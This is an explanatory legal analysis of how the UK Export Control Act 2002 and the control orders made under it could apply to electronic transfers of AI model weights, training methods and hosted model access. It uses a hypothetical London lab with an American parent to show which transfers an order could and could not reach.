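# UK Export Control Act powers over electronic transfers of AI technology and model weights

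## What is the Export Control Act 2002, and why is it being considered for AI?

The Export Control Act 2002 is the main British statute on strategic exports, meaning weapons, military equipment, and civilian items with military uses. It lets the Secretary of State, a senior minister, prohibit sending goods or technology abroad or require a licence for it. The power over technology covers information sent by email or shared in conversation. Parliament passed the Act long before anyone had trained a large AI model, and it is mostly used to control items such as aircraft parts, firearms and encryption equipment.

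The Export Control Act 2002 is relevant to AI because the UK has no AI statute under which ministers could hold back a dangerous model. In January 2026 a parliamentarian asked whether ministers could delay or prohibit the release of a model that the UK AI Security Institute, the state body that tests advanced models, judged to pose a serious risk of helping people develop chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. In its written reply, *Artificial Intelligence* (Narayan, 2026), the technology department took the position that AI should be regulated at the point of use, and pointed to powers in existing sectoral laws. TechRound, a technology news site, reports that the Labour and Co-operative MP Alex Sobel has proposed, with the backing of 11 MPs, an amendment to the Cyber Security and Resilience Bill that would go further and let ministers shut down AI systems and data centres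 in an emergency.

That would be a new power, and new powers take time to create. In *Existing authorities for oversight of frontier AI models*, Bullock, Van Arsdale and colleagues (2024) had already examined which existing US laws could provide some oversight. They thought a robust system for tracking and licensing the most capable models would almost certainly need new legislation, but they found export rules among the particularly promising existing options. The Export Control Act is the obvious British counterpart to those rules.

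### Model weights and the automation of AI research

An AI model is stored as a file of numbers called model weights. Developers run a training process, often on thousands of specialised chips for weeks or months, that adjusts these numbers until the model can write, program or reason. Training is the expensive part, and afterwards anyone with the file and enough computing power can run the model, retrain it for another purpose, remove safeguards that the developer trained into it, or pass it on.

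Losing model weights is unlike most of the losses that export officials worry about. A machine tool shipped to the wrong buyer is a single object in one place, and it will eventually need spare parts. Copying weights leaves the original file where it was, and the copy works exactly as well. Its new owner can make more copies in an afternoon. Nobody can later confirm that every copy has been deleted, and the developer cannot cut off the new owner as it could a customer who uses the model through the company's own servers. A control on weights therefore has to work before the first copy leaves. Research results are just as hard to recall and are smaller. A better training method may fit on a page or be short enough for one engineer to explain to another on a call.

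Governments already had reasons to care about who holds powerful models, such as the risk of hacking, and the automation of AI research adds a stronger one. In a September 2026 post on measuring the pace of AI development, the American company Anthropic estimated that its model Claude had led 26% of the company's AI research and development work in August, under human supervision, up from less than 1% in February. METR, an independent evaluator of AI models, reported a similar trend in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly and are getting harder to measure* (November 2026). METR measures the length of task that a model can complete half the time, based on how long the task takes a skilled human. On its tasks, which are mostly software, that length is doubling about every 3.6 months.

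If those trends continue, anyone who copied a model's weights would gain the equivalent of a good part of a laboratory's research staff. They could set many instances to work on a successor model, limited mainly by chips. A government that received a credible warning, for example that a laboratory's models were close to improving themselves with little human help, might well want to keep the weights and methods where they were. It might fear that a hostile state would get them, or that a company would move the work somewhere with looser rules. It might also just want a few months to investigate.

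A University of Surrey press release on a paper about frontier AI export controls describes Britain as having deep strength in AI research but little native development of frontier models, even though Google DeepMind began there. If that is right, research results may matter at least as much as finished weights for British export controls.

### From a wartime law to the 2002 Act

For more than sixty years, British export control rested on an emergency measure, the Import, Export and Customs Powers (Defence) Act 1939. It gave ministers a general power to control imports and exports of goods, but did not cover technology sent without a physical object. According to the Department of Trade and Industry's explanatory notes to the *Export Control Act 2002*, people at the time regarded the 1939 Act as temporary. It stayed in force after the war, still legally dependent on "the emergency" of 1939,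 until the Import and Export Control Act 1990 removed that condition and let it continue indefinitely. The 1990 Act went through Parliament unopposed, according to The Independent's *Labour feels the sting of Scott's criticism*.

This changed only after a scandal. The government had prosecuted executives of Matrix Churchill, an engineering firm, over exports of machine tools to Iraq, and Oxford University Press' *The Scott Report* recounts how the trial collapsed. Ministers had signed certificates to keep official documents out of court, but the judge rejected the certificates and most of the documents came out. Alan Clark, one of the ministers involved, then admitted that he had been "economical with the actualité" in earlier evidence and had known that the machine tools could be used to make shells. After the collapse, the government set up an inquiry under Lord Justice Scott into whether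 ministers and departments had followed their own policy, and his five-volume report was published in February 1996.

Much of the public argument was about ministers' conduct, but Scott's complaint about the statute itself bears on AI. The Quadripartite Committee's *First Report* (2007) quotes a description of the 1939 Act as giving government "unfettered power to impose whatever export controls it wishes". Parliament gave little scrutiny to secondary legislation made under the Act, and the Act did not indicate what purposes controls should serve. Scott later subtitled a lecture on the subject "40 years of abuse of power". But the government of the day told the Commons on 15 February 1996 that the legislation had served its purpose effectively since the war (Hansard, 1996).

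Even so, reform was slow. The government published a White Paper, a formal statement of its proposals, in July 1998 and a draft bill in March 2001. The two Houses were still settling amendments on 24 July 2002, the day the bill became law. The new powers came into force on 30 October 2003, and the repeal of the old export powers took effect on 1 May 2004.

The 2002 Act deals with both of Scott's criticisms. Section 5 and a Schedule limit the grounds on which ministers may impose controls. They may do so to carry out an international obligation, or to control military equipment and technology, cultural objects, or things capable of causing certain listed harms, which include damage to national security, the spread of weapons of mass destruction, and terrorism or serious crime. Section 13 lets Parliament reject ministers' orders, and section 10 requires the Secretary of State to report every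 year. The exception for orders that expire within 12 months matters a great deal for AI. These orders are exempt from the limits in section 5, so ministers still have, on a temporary basis, something close to the power Scott objected to.

The Act also added a power, absent from the 1939 law, to control intangible transfers, in which someone sends technology without shipping an object. In 2007 the Quadripartite Committee, the Commons committee that then scrutinised arms exports, concluded that the Act had achieved its "relatively narrow" aims, but it was not convinced that the controls covered every intangible transfer.

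### Four kinds of control, and the layers beneath them

The Act provides for four kinds of control:

- Export controls, under section 1, apply to the physical removal of goods from the UK.
- Transfer controls, under section 2, apply to the sending of technology by any means other than the export of goods, so that they take in email, telephone calls and speech.
- Technical assistance controls, under section 3, apply to services that people provide abroad in connection with goods or technology, such as repairing equipment for a foreign weapons programme.
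- Trade controls, under section 4, apply to buying, selling and moving goods, including deals that a British broker arranges between two other countries.

Ministers may use the last two only in connection with controls on exports or transfers. Section 2 is the important power for AI, since weights and research results normally travel over networks.

The Act empowers the Secretary of State to impose these controls through secondary legislation called control orders. The Act itself does not mention aircraft parts, for example, so any restriction on a British manufacturer selling a military aircraft part to a customer in India comes from an order. The main one is the Export Control Order 2008. It replaced several earlier orders and took effect on 6 April 2009, according to an archived government guide also called *Export Control Act 2002*.

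The 2008 Order uses the UK Military List, in its Schedule 2, to set which military items need an export licence. The list's entries are numbered ML1 to ML22. The manufacturer needs a licence because its part falls under ML10, which covers aircraft and their components. A standard individual export licence would let it ship a stated quantity to a stated customer. If the customer also asks for the technical drawings, the manufacturer needs permission to email them, because military technology has its own entry, ML22. Neither case is unusual. The Export Control Joint Unit's *Strategic export controls commentary* (2026) counts 678 permanent standard individual licences for ML10 items in 2025 and 362 for ML22.

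Dual-use items, which have both civil and military uses, are listed separately in the Assimilated Dual-Use Regulation. Imaging cameras are a typical entry. The regulation is a former EU law that still governs dual-use exports from Great Britain, while Northern Ireland follows the current EU version. According to Global Sanctions, a guide for practitioners, most entries on the British lists come from agreements among groups of supplier countries, such as the Wassenaar Arrangement, and the UK adds some of its own. Ministers revise the lists often. Mr. Sanctions' *Notice to Exporters 2026/24* (2026), a copy of the official notice, sets out amendments to both lists that went before Parliament on 3 November 2026, with a planned start date of 1 December. An unlisted item can still need a licence because of what the buyer may do with it.

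The Act allows prison terms of up to ten years for breaking a control order, but the system exists mainly to let trade through. The Export Control Joint Unit reports that, of 10,921 decisions on standard individual licences in 2025, 10,416 granted a licence and 501 refused one. For less sensitive trade, open general export licences let any registered exporter send stated items to stated countries without applying each time. The Act clearly allows prohibition as well as licensing, but an order meant to keep a whole class of technology in the country would fit poorly with how the system normally works.

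### Who decides

The Act gives its powers to "the Secretary of State" without saying which one. For strategic exports it is the business secretary, who decides both what the rules cover and whether a particular exporter gets a licence. Jonathan Reynolds has held the post since July 2026, when he returned to it in Prime Minister Andy Burnham's reshuffle (Jones, *Reynolds returns to a beefed-up business brief as Burnham axes DSIT*, 2026). At the same time, his department, the Department for Business and Trade, became the Department for Business, Innovation, Science and Trade (Cabinet Office, *Machinery of Government changes*, 2026).

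The Export Control Joint Unit (ECJU) sits inside the business department and runs the licensing system day to day, with staff from that department, the Foreign, Commonwealth and Development Office and the Ministry of Defence. HM Government's *United Kingdom Strategic Export Controls Annual Report 2025* (2026) sets out who advises on what. The Foreign Office advises on issues such as human rights, sanctions and the UK's international obligations. The Ministry of Defence considers whether someone could use an export against British or allied forces. The National Cyber Security Centre advises on sensitive communications and computer technology, and the Department for Energy Security and Net Zero advises on chemical and nuclear exports. HM Revenue and Customs enforces the controls but has no say in licensing.

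Much of the government's AI expertise is now in the Cabinet Office, which took over AI strategy and the AI Security Institute in the July changes. The annual report does not list the institute among the bodies that advise on licences. A business secretary deciding on model weights would presumably consult it anyway, but would have little settled practice to follow. *AI and Intellectual Property*, by the barristers' chambers 3PB, calls the application of these controls to algorithms, datasets and model weights an evolving area, which the ECJU and other regulators interpret case by case.

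The Act gives ministers wide power over technology that leaves the country, although Parliament designed it around the arms trade. Could they use it to stop model weights or research results from leaving the UK, and what would such an order not cover?

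## Do model weights and research results count as "technology", and when are they "transferred"?

Ministers can prohibit or license the transfer of "technology of any description" under section 2 of the *Export Control Act 2002*. How much of AI that covers depends mostly on the meaning of "technology" and "transfer", and the Act defines both very widely. The rules now in force use narrower definitions, but these are in secondary legislation, so ministers could change them in a new order as long as they stayed within the Act's definitions.

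Suppose a London lab, incorporated in England and owned by an American company, has trained a powerful model. Copies of the weights are on servers in London and California, and staff in both countries are working on a successor. Ministers receive a credible warning about the model and want to stop the weights and the methods behind them from going any further abroad.

### What counts as technology

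Section 2(6) defines technology as information that can be used in connection with the development, production or use of goods or software, any industrial or commercial activity, or "an activity of any other kind whatsoever". This includes "information comprised in software".

Almost any information would pass this test, including a bakery's bread recipe or a football coach's notes. The information need not be secret, advanced or dangerous, and nobody needs to have used it yet. The limits on the power come instead from the restrictions on what longer-lasting orders may cover, the protection for scientific communication and publication, and the wording of each order. An order could, for example, cover the weights of any model trained with more than a stated amount of computing power. Section 2(3) also lets ministers describe technology by its possible uses, so an order could cover information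 for use in automating AI research.

Most of what the London lab produces easily qualifies as technology. Training code is software, and the definition expressly covers information in software. A training method, such as a recipe for which data to show the model and in what order, is information that helps people develop software, whether it appears in a paper or a chat message. Experimental results also qualify, including failures, because a table showing that twenty approaches did not work would save another lab from trying them.

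Unwritten know-how is harder to classify. Once an engineer tells somebody which warning signs during a training run can safely be ignored, that knowledge is clearly information, and the Act's definition of transfer includes "oral communication". But some skills, such as good judgement about which experiment to run next, show only in the work and can't be written down and sent. It also seems unlikely that an engineer transfers technology just by flying abroad with it in her head. Section 2 covers transfers to a "place" abroad as well as to a person, which leaves some room to argue otherwise, but on that reading every trip abroad by a well-informed person would be a transfer.

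### Are model weights "information"?

The best argument that weights fall outside the definition is that "technology" means knowledge about how to make or operate things, so a blueprint for an engine would count but the engine itself would not. The wording supports this reading. Parliament could have written "information or software" if it had wanted to control software as such. Instead, the definition mentions software as something that may contain information and, alongside goods, as something that people develop, produce and use with the help of information. Weights look more like the engine, because whoever receives them gets a working product without an explanation, and nobody can learn how the model works by reading through billions of numbers.

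Arguments in two recent court cases support the same conclusion. The photo agency Getty Images sued Stability AI, claiming that the weights of its image generator, Stable Diffusion, were an infringing copy of Getty's photographs. The High Court rejected this claim in November 2025. Mondaq's *Getty fails in the UK courts in its secondary copyright infringement claims* quotes the judge's finding that the model stored none of the photographs and that its weights were "purely the product of the patterns and features" it had learned. In the other case, the company Emotional Perception wanted to patent a neural network that recommends music and other files. It argued that weights are not a computer program, because a programmer has to understand a problem before writing logical commands to solve it, whereas training can produce weights that solve a problem nobody understands.

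The argument that weights are technology is stronger. The definition covers information that is capable of use, and does not require that a human can read it. A file of numbers that enables a computer to write working code is information in the ordinary sense, and people use it for all kinds of activities. *Getty* gives little support to the opposing view. Paul, Weiss' *Getty Images v Stability AI* explains that the parties had agreed that the weights stored no visual information from the training images, and the court had to decide only whether such weights could be an infringing copy. Learned patterns and features are still information, even if the weights store no images.

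In its 2024 Emotional Perception judgment, published by The National Archives, the Court of Appeal held that weights are a computer program, meaning a set of instructions for a computer to do something. Different weights make the same machine process information differently. The court thought it irrelevant that training, not a human, had produced the instructions. The company then won its appeal to the UK Supreme Court on other grounds, but the press summary of *Emotional Perception AI Limited v Comptroller General of Patents* (2026) records that the justices also considered a neural network to be a program. They described it as a set of instructions for manipulating data, in which the weights work together with other mathematical operations. This fits the phrase "information comprised in software" fairly well, since the weights are then part of the information that makes up the program.

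These decisions concern patents and copyright, so they do not settle what "technology" means in export law, but they would probably still influence a court. The Act does not define "software", and guidance for exporters, such as the University of Cambridge's *Guidance for technology and software controls* (2025), treats it as a collection of programs. Parliament did not have large AI models in mind in 2002, but that would not matter much. The Court of Appeal relied on a distinction Lord Leggatt had drawn in an earlier case about digital newspapers, that the class of things a statutory expression covers can grow while its meaning stays the same.

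The engine reading also has a practical problem. A program sent by email is not goods, so if it were not technology either, ministers could not control it under the Act. They have assumed from the beginning that they can. The order reproduced in vLex's *Export of Goods, Transfer of Technology and Provision of Technical Assistance (Control)* (2003), which ministers made under section 2 among other powers, already covered transfers of software as well as technology, and the 2008 Order still does. Ministers' practice cannot widen the Act, but a court would hesitate to find that they had misread it for twenty years.

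### The four routes in section 2(2)

The London lab makes a transfer under section 2 if it emails its weights to California, but exports goods under section 1 if it posts them on a hard drive. To stop both, ministers would have to use both powers.

Section 2(2) lets ministers control transfers by four routes:

- Transfers from the UK to a person or place abroad.
- Transfers between people or places abroad, but only if a "United Kingdom person" makes the transfer or has it within their control.
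- Transfers within the UK, but only if there is reason to believe that someone may use the technology abroad.
- Transfers from abroad into the UK, but only if a United Kingdom person makes or controls the transfer and there is reason to believe that someone may use the technology abroad.

The powers cover transfers abroad "by a person or from a place" in the UK, and either is enough. If someone in California who works for the American parent downloads the weights from the London server, the technology has left a place in the UK, even if nobody in London was involved. If an engineer in London instructs the California server to send its copy to a partner in Singapore, a person in the UK has transferred the weights abroad, even though the file never passes through the country.

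The power over transfers between foreign places depends on who counts as a United Kingdom person. Under section 11 of the *Export Control Act 2002*, the term covers any body incorporated under the law of any part of the UK, Scottish partnerships, and United Kingdom nationals. These nationals include British citizens and several smaller groups, such as British Nationals (Overseas), many of whom are from Hong Kong. Ownership doesn't matter, so the London lab is a United Kingdom person even though it is wholly owned by its American parent, which is not. Living in Britain doesn't matter either, so a British citizen who has spent twenty years in San Francisco qualifies, while a French researcher who has worked just as long in London does not.

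The Act does not define "within the control of", a phrase that matters a lot for a multinational company. If the lab tells a contractor in California to send the weights to a customer in Japan, the transfer is surely within the lab's control. The answer is much less clear if the lab formally owns the weights but the parent's engineers can copy them without asking.

Suppose the lab gives its weights to another London company that plans to run them in an Irish data centre. Ministers could control this transfer within the UK, even though both companies are British, because the weights are expected to be used in Ireland. They could not control it if nobody had reason to expect use abroad.

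Control over technology coming into the UK is more surprising, since export law does not usually cover imports. It would apply if the lab downloaded new weights from California to pass them on to a customer in Europe. The provision presumably exists to stop British companies and nationals from using Britain as a staging post.

Ministers have made little use of the last three routes. Article 10 of *The Export Control Order 2008* (2008) controls transfers within the UK where the technology is expected to be used abroad and the person making the transfer knows that it is for weapons of mass destruction, or has been told by the Secretary of State that it may be. British people who transfer technology while overseas need a UK licence only for transfers related to such weapons. An order on AI could apply the same routes to a much wider range of transfers.

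### Help given abroad

People can take an ability to another country without sending a file or explaining a method. Section 3 addresses this by letting ministers control "technical assistance" outside the UK, meaning services that people provide or use, or could use, in connection with developing, producing or using goods or technology. A London researcher who spends three months in California helping the parent company train its next model provides such a service, even if she takes no files with her. The controls can also cover anyone who agrees to give help or arranges for someone else to give it.

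Section 3 covers acts done outside the UK only if the person doing them is a United Kingdom person or acts under the control of one. The explanatory notes to the *Export Control Act 2002* give the example of a British company that provides assistance through a foreign employee. The London lab therefore could not avoid a control by sending its French researcher instead of a British one. But section 3 would no longer apply to her work if she resigned, moved to California and took a job with the parent, which is quite a large gap for a lab with an international staff. It would still apply to a British colleague who did the same, because he would remain a United Kingdom person.

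These controls must be connected with controls on exports or transfers. That should not be difficult in practice, because an order that stopped the lab from sending its weights abroad could also stop it from helping others to run, modify or retrain them.

### Cloud storage, remote log-in, laptops and calls

The Act does not explain when a transfer through shared computer systems takes place. The ECJU gives its view in *Exporting military or dual-use technology* (2021), its guidance on the rules in force. The guidance is not law, but it interprets wording very close to section 2. The law firm Fieldfisher found the guidance far less detailed on cloud storage than the American equivalent, and pointed out that it leaves companies to judge which safeguards are good enough.

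The ECJU looks at where the sender and the intended recipient are. Nationality matters only for British people acting overseas. The London lab could show controlled technology to an American or Chinese colleague in its London office without a licence, unless the technology was for use in weapons of mass destruction abroad. It would need a licence before a British colleague opened the same file in Lisbon. The technology's origin doesn't matter, so the lab needs a UK licence to send on American technology it received from its parent.

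The location of servers does not matter either, in the ECJU's view. In one of its examples, a company that stores naval gun designs on servers abroad needs no licence because it allows only employees in the UK to open them. In another, a British employee sends technology from a server in Iceland to a recipient in South Africa whose server is in Thailand. The ECJU treats this as a transfer from the UK to South Africa. By the same logic, the London lab could keep controlled weights in a California data centre without a licence, so long as only people in the UK could open them.

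If someone abroad controls access, however, the ECJU treats the upload as a transfer to that person's location, even if the server is in London. It also expects multinational companies with shared computer systems to obtain licences for access by their overseas offices. For a subsidiary such as the London lab, who manages the user accounts may therefore matter more than where the servers are.

An emergency order could be stricter and prohibit the lab from storing weights on any foreign server, even if only people in London had the password, because section 2(2) covers transfers to a "place" abroad. Ministers might want this because another government can order a data centre in its territory to hand over what it stores. But the 2008 Order also refers to a "person or place", and the ECJU still goes by the recipient's location, so a stricter rule would need explicit wording.

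An employee who logs in from abroad and opens controlled technology transfers it to the country they are in, even if they do not intend to pass it on. The company needs a licence before the employee opens it. If an overseas team will be able to open a file as soon as it is saved, the company needs the licence before anyone saves it. Technicians at a cloud provider are not intended recipients if the owner has protected the file from them, for instance by encrypting it. An overseas security tester who is likely to view the technology is an intended recipient. The owner of the technology, not the cloud provider, is responsible for compliance.

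Taking a laptop abroad with controlled technology on it also requires a licence, and Cambridge warns its staff that this applies even if they do not plan to share anything. Legally, this is an export of goods, although the ECJU calls everything a transfer for simplicity. One of the ECJU's examples could easily arise at the London lab. An American employee visiting the UK downloads a file that his American employer controls. He needs no UK licence for the download, because the technology is coming into the country. He does need one to fly home with the file on his laptop, even though his employer already has it.

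The ECJU considers that someone on a video call makes a transfer if they share a screen that shows controlled technology, read out the relevant part of a document, or describe it closely enough to have the same effect. The host must therefore know where each participant is during the call. If somebody abroad later watches a recording, that can be another transfer. The 2008 Order covers speech over the telephone only if the technology is in a document that the speaker reads out or closely describes. Section 2 of the Act has no such limit, so an emergency order could also cover an engineer who explains a training method from memory.

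### Does answering queries transfer anything?

Most users of powerful models send queries to the developer's servers and get answers back, without ever receiving the weights. If the London lab answers a query from a customer in Brazil, has it transferred technology?

A company that lets customers use a model hosted on its server has not transferred the weights, because they stay on the server, where customers can neither copy nor inspect them. The ECJU takes this approach to controlled design software, so a company does not need a licence to let people use it online. Global Sanctions' *Export controls* describes a similar position in export controls generally, where hosted software does not usually count as an export if the customer receives no executable software. The *Getty* case offers a parallel from copyright law, in which Paul, Weiss reports that the High Court treated downloads of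 Stable Diffusion's weights in the UK as "importation". But Taylor Wessing (2026), a law firm writing while an appeal was pending, pointed out that this applied only to the downloadable version, because the weights behind the web version stayed on servers abroad.

The answers are different because each one is information that the lab sends from London to a person abroad, so section 2 can apply. In the design software example, the ECJU adds that an overseas customer who downloads the resulting data may need to be covered by a licence if the data contains controlled technology. Ministers could therefore prohibit the lab from sending certain kinds of answers abroad, such as code for training advanced models. If the model can do AI research, those answers might be worth nearly as much as the weights. A customer could have it design experiments, or could collect enough of its answers to train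 an imitation.

Sorting millions of answers by subject would be difficult, and section 3 might allow a simpler rule. Technical assistance means "services", and the definition does not require a human to perform them. If the London lab runs a model that fixes a foreign company's training code, the lab is arguably providing a service in connection with the development of technology. Ministers could argue that a ban on this service is connected with a ban on transferring the weights, because otherwise people abroad would get much of the benefit of the weights without receiving the file.

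A court might not accept this. Parliament was probably thinking of repair crews and consultants, although the courts' willingness to apply old words to new things weakens that objection. Location is a bigger problem, because section 3 covers assistance provided "outside the United Kingdom", and the lab could argue that it provides the service on its servers in London, wherever the customer is. According to the Chaudfontaine Newsletter (2026), the US House of Representatives passed a bill in January 2026, the Remote Access Security Act, to bring remote access expressly within American export controls, and in March it was awaiting action in the Senate. Ministers who wanted to stop hosted access from abroad would be wise to name it in the order, but they could still face a challenge over whether the Act allowed it.

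### What could an order reach at the London lab?

Suppose that ministers make an order covering the lab's weights and training methods as broadly as sections 2 and 3 allow. Leaving aside the separate protection for scientific communication, it would apply as follows:

| Act | Could the Act reach it? | Why |
|---|---|---|
| A London engineer uploads new weights to the parent's server in California | Yes | Transfer from the UK |
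| The parent's employee in California downloads weights from the London server | Yes | Transfer from a place in the UK |
| A London researcher explains a training method to the parent on a video call | Yes | Speech counts as a transfer |
| The lab sends a researcher to California to help train the successor | Yes | Technical assistance under a UK company's control |
| The lab gives weights to a London company that will run them in Ireland | Yes | Transfer within the UK with use abroad expected |
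| The lab's London servers answer queries from customers abroad | Partly | Answers can be technology; a ban on the whole service is arguable |
| The parent's American staff run or retrain the copy already in California | No | No transfer from the UK, and no United Kingdom person involved |

The last row could matter most, because the parent already has what ministers want to keep. Section 2 covers transfers of technology, and running a model that is already on one's own server is not normally a transfer. A lawyer might argue that running a large model involves copying its weights from storage to many machines, and that each copy is a transfer between two places abroad. That argument would make no difference for the parent's American staff, because neither they nor the parent are United Kingdom persons. The staff could even send the weights to another company in the United States or elsewhere.

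An order could, however, prohibit a British citizen on the parent's staff from sending the weights to a colleague or another company, because that would be a transfer between places abroad by a United Kingdom person. The parent could avoid this by having an American send the weights instead.

The lab might also have kept some control over the California copy, for example by holding the encryption keys or requiring the parent's engineers to get its approval each time they open the file. Ministers could then forbid the lab from giving access, because the transfer would be within a United Kingdom person's control. But in a corporate group the parent usually controls the subsidiary, appointing its directors and often managing its computer systems. If the parent's engineers can already open the weights without help from London, an order could cut them off from new versions and the London staff's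 advice, but they could keep running and retraining the copy they have.

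## Are AI models and AI research controlled under the rules in force now?

The London lab probably does not need a licence today to send the weights of a general-purpose model to its parent in California. The Act would let ministers require one, but the orders and regulations in force are much narrower. Global Sanctions describes three situations in which an exporter must apply for a licence: the item is on the UK's control lists, there is concern about how it will be used, or trade sanctions cover it. A general-purpose model sent to an American company would not usually fit any of them.

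Some of the lab's other work could well come under the export control lists, including research on AI chips and any model the lab has adapted for a military sensor or for writing hacking tools.

### How the lists define technology and software

The UK government's *UK Strategic Export Control List* (2025) gathers the control lists into one document but has no legal force of its own. Its text comes from the legislation, mainly the UK Military List and two dual-use lists, a short national one in Schedule 3 to the 2008 Order and the much longer Annex I to the Assimilated Dual-Use Regulation.

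On these lists, technology means "specific information necessary" for the development, production or use of goods (or of goods or software, in the 2008 Order's schedules). This is much narrower than the Act's definition, which is broad enough to include a bread recipe. The information must also relate to an item that has its own entry.

Technical notes list blueprints, manuals and "models" among the forms that information can take. The drafters presumably meant engineering models, since the word comes between "diagrams" and "formulae". But SIPRI, a Stockholm institute that studies arms and conflict, concluded in a 2026 analysis that the wording could conceivably include AI algorithms, training data and fully trained models.

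Weights might also be software. The lists define software as one or more programs, and a program as a sequence of instructions that a computer can carry out. The Court of Appeal described a neural network in similar terms in the Emotional Perception case, although billions of numbers that chips multiply in parallel are a little harder to describe as a "sequence".

The classification matters because software and technology face different tests. Software that no entry names generally needs a licence only if it was "specially designed or modified" for a listed item, while technology needs one only if it is "required" for a listed item.

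### "Specially designed" and "required"

Annex I has ten categories, including electronics, computers and marine equipment. Each has separate sections for equipment, test equipment, materials, software and technology, and most software and technology entries refer back to the equipment. Checking whether a model needs a licence therefore means first finding a listed item and then working out how the model relates to it.

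Suppose the listed item is a sonar system. A naval engineer abroad could use the London lab's general-purpose model to write code for the sonar, but the model is not specially designed for sonar. The lists do not define "specially designed", and SIPRI reports that some states interpret it more strictly than others. Even so, it is hard to see how the phrase could cover a model that the lab trained for a wide range of unrelated tasks.

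The result would probably change if a defence company paid the lab to retrain a copy of the model on recordings of submarines, to help the sonar pick out sounds its operators miss. The lab would then have modified the software for use with a listed item, so it would probably need a licence to send the retrained copy abroad. It would probably not need one for the original, even though the two sets of weights might be nearly identical.

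The test for technology is also narrow. "Required" covers only information that is "peculiarly responsible" for the performance or functions that put the item on the list. If the sonar is listed because of its range, required technology includes the method that gives it that range but not a textbook on acoustics. SIPRI finds that basic machine-learning algorithms would fail this test in most cases because they have so many uses, even where the finished model needs a licence. The lab's general method for training large models would fail for the same reason, even though it helped produce the submarine detector.

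Training data is somewhere in between. SIPRI considers that raw data does not enable any particular use, but developers often reveal a purpose when they select and label it. Thousands of labelled submarine recordings suggest a specific purpose, unlike a copy of much of the internet. SIPRI proposes looking for such signs at each stage of a model's development. This should work fairly well for arms manufacturers, many of which collect and label their own data. It works less well for off-the-shelf models, which someone may later build into a sensitive military system without the developer intending it.

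A general-purpose model falls outside the controls because it is not peculiarly responsible for any listed performance. Its many civil uses alone would not exempt it, because under a general note to Annex I, technology required for a listed item needs a licence even if it can also be used for unlisted items.

The lab could also produce listed technology by using its model for science. For example, one entry covers technology for coatings that protect certain ceramic composites from corrosion at more than 1,100°C. If the model worked out how to make such a coating, the lab would need to treat the method as listed technology, just as if a chemist had found it. The model's weights would remain unlisted.

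The law is less clear when the weights themselves contain listed information. Suppose a manufacturer lets the lab train a model on unpublished drawings of a military engine, and the model can reproduce them on request. Sending the weights abroad would then arguably send the drawings too. The argument is weaker for a model trained on public information, which the controls generally exempt. But a very capable model might use public science to work out an unpublished weapon design that was not in its training data, and the drafters did not write the definitions with this possibility in mind.

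The lab has to make the first judgement itself. SIPRI warns that some companies and researchers might not realise they are exporters. Officials also have difficulty noticing mistakes, because nobody declares an upload at a port. Proving a violation can take specialised audits and digital forensics.

### Models that can hack

The entries in Annex I that come closest to covering a frontier model may be those on hacking. Annex I defines "intrusion software" as software specially designed or modified to avoid detection or defeat a computer's protections, and that extracts or changes data or makes the computer run outside instructions. Entry 4D004 covers software "specially designed or modified" to generate, control or deliver intrusion software.

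An AI model that writes working attacks is software that generates intrusion software. Whether it needs a licence depends again on whether it was "specially designed or modified" for that purpose. A general coding model that is good at hacking probably doesn't need one, but a version that the lab has retrained to write attacks for a security-testing company probably does. Many cases would be less clear, for example if the lab deliberately included thousands of hacking exercises in the training of a general-purpose model, but they made up only a small part of it.

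Research results could come under a neighbouring entry, 4E001.c, which covers technology for developing intrusion software. Unlike the rest of 4E001, it does not refer to the general note containing the "required" test, so the lab would have more reason to worry about a paper explaining how to train a model to exploit software flaws. The entry has exceptions for reporting or analysing vulnerabilities so that someone can fix them, and for responding to cyber incidents. Neither exception applies to the software entry, 4D004.

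### The lists cover AI chips, but what about AI models?

The most natural place for an entry on AI models would be Category 4 of Annex I, which covers computers. In the December 2025 list, no entry in that category names AI models or their weights, and neither does the UK's own dual-use list in Schedule 3. The word "weights" appears in Category 4 only in a note on "neural computers". These are machines whose hardware can adjust the strength of its own connections, so they do not include ordinary servers that run neural networks.

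Ministers have concentrated on hardware instead. Under *The Export Control (Amendment) Regulations 2024*, exporters have needed a licence since 1 April 2024 to send certain advanced chips to any destination. A chip qualifies if it can exchange at least 600 gigabytes of data per second with other chips and has a "total processing performance" of at least 6,000. To work out this score, an exporter multiplies the number of operations the chip performs per second, in trillions, by the number of bits in each operation. The regulations give the example of a chip with two processors, each capable of 200 trillion 16-bit operations per second:

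2 × 200 × 16 = 6,400

This chip is over the threshold. The entry expressly includes graphics processors and tensor processors, the main types of chip companies use to train large models.

The 2024 regulations also covered computers containing these chips, software specially designed or modified for developing or producing such computers, and technology for developing, producing or using them. The lab might therefore need a licence to send abroad a model it had built specially to design AI servers, or its own research on designing them. The general-purpose model it trains on those servers is different because it is not specially designed or modified for developing or producing them.

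Model weights are hard to classify as technology for the "use" of a listed computer, even though the computer runs them, because the lists define "use" as operating, installing, maintaining and repairing equipment. The "required" test also limits the entry to information responsible for the computer's listed performance, and weights do not make the chips faster. An engineer's notes on installing a cluster of listed computers fit the wording better, although most of them would probably fail the "required" test too.

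The explanatory note to the regulations describes these chip controls as controls on emerging technology that the UK was introducing alongside like-minded countries. They did not come from a new agreement in one of the large supplier groups. A minister signed the regulations on 7 March 2024 and they took effect 25 days later, so ministers can add a new technology to the lists without waiting for global consensus.

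The next big change came on 16 December 2025, when the government moved the 2024 entries from Schedule 3 of the 2008 Order into a new "500 series" in Annex I, according to the Export Control Joint Unit's notice to exporters, *NTE 2025/30* (2025). The chips are now in entry 3A501.a.16 and the computers in 4A507. The government also added more chipmaking equipment, including lithography machines, which print circuit patterns, and deposition machines, which lay down thin layers of material. Another new entry covers electronic assemblies with chips that users can reconfigure. The notice lists no new entry for AI models.

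The most recent amendments, the Export Control (Amendment) Regulations 2026 (SI 2026/1150), were due to take effect on 1 December 2026. According to the official notice that Mr. Sanctions reproduces, they update controls on semiconductor manufacturing equipment, "advanced computing technologies" and specialised materials. The notice does not name individual control entries, so it is unclear from the notice alone whether "advanced computing technologies" includes anything on models or weights.

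A parallel change in the EU suggests that it does not. The Brussels Times' *EU tightens export controls on high-tech goods with military potential* (2026) reports that in September the European Commission updated the EU list to reflect the same 2025 reviews by the supplier groups. The advanced computing items it mentions, integrated circuits and electronic assemblies, are both hardware. The British entries are probably similar, but a lab with weights to send should check the regulations before relying on that.

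### Northern Ireland

A lab in Belfast has to use the EU's dual-use list instead of Annex I under the Windsor Framework, which governs Northern Ireland's trading position after Brexit. The two lists are similar but change on different dates. In 2025, the EU's update took effect in Northern Ireland on 15 November, a month before the British changes. The Export Control Joint Unit said the chip entries were moved into Annex I to align the two lists.

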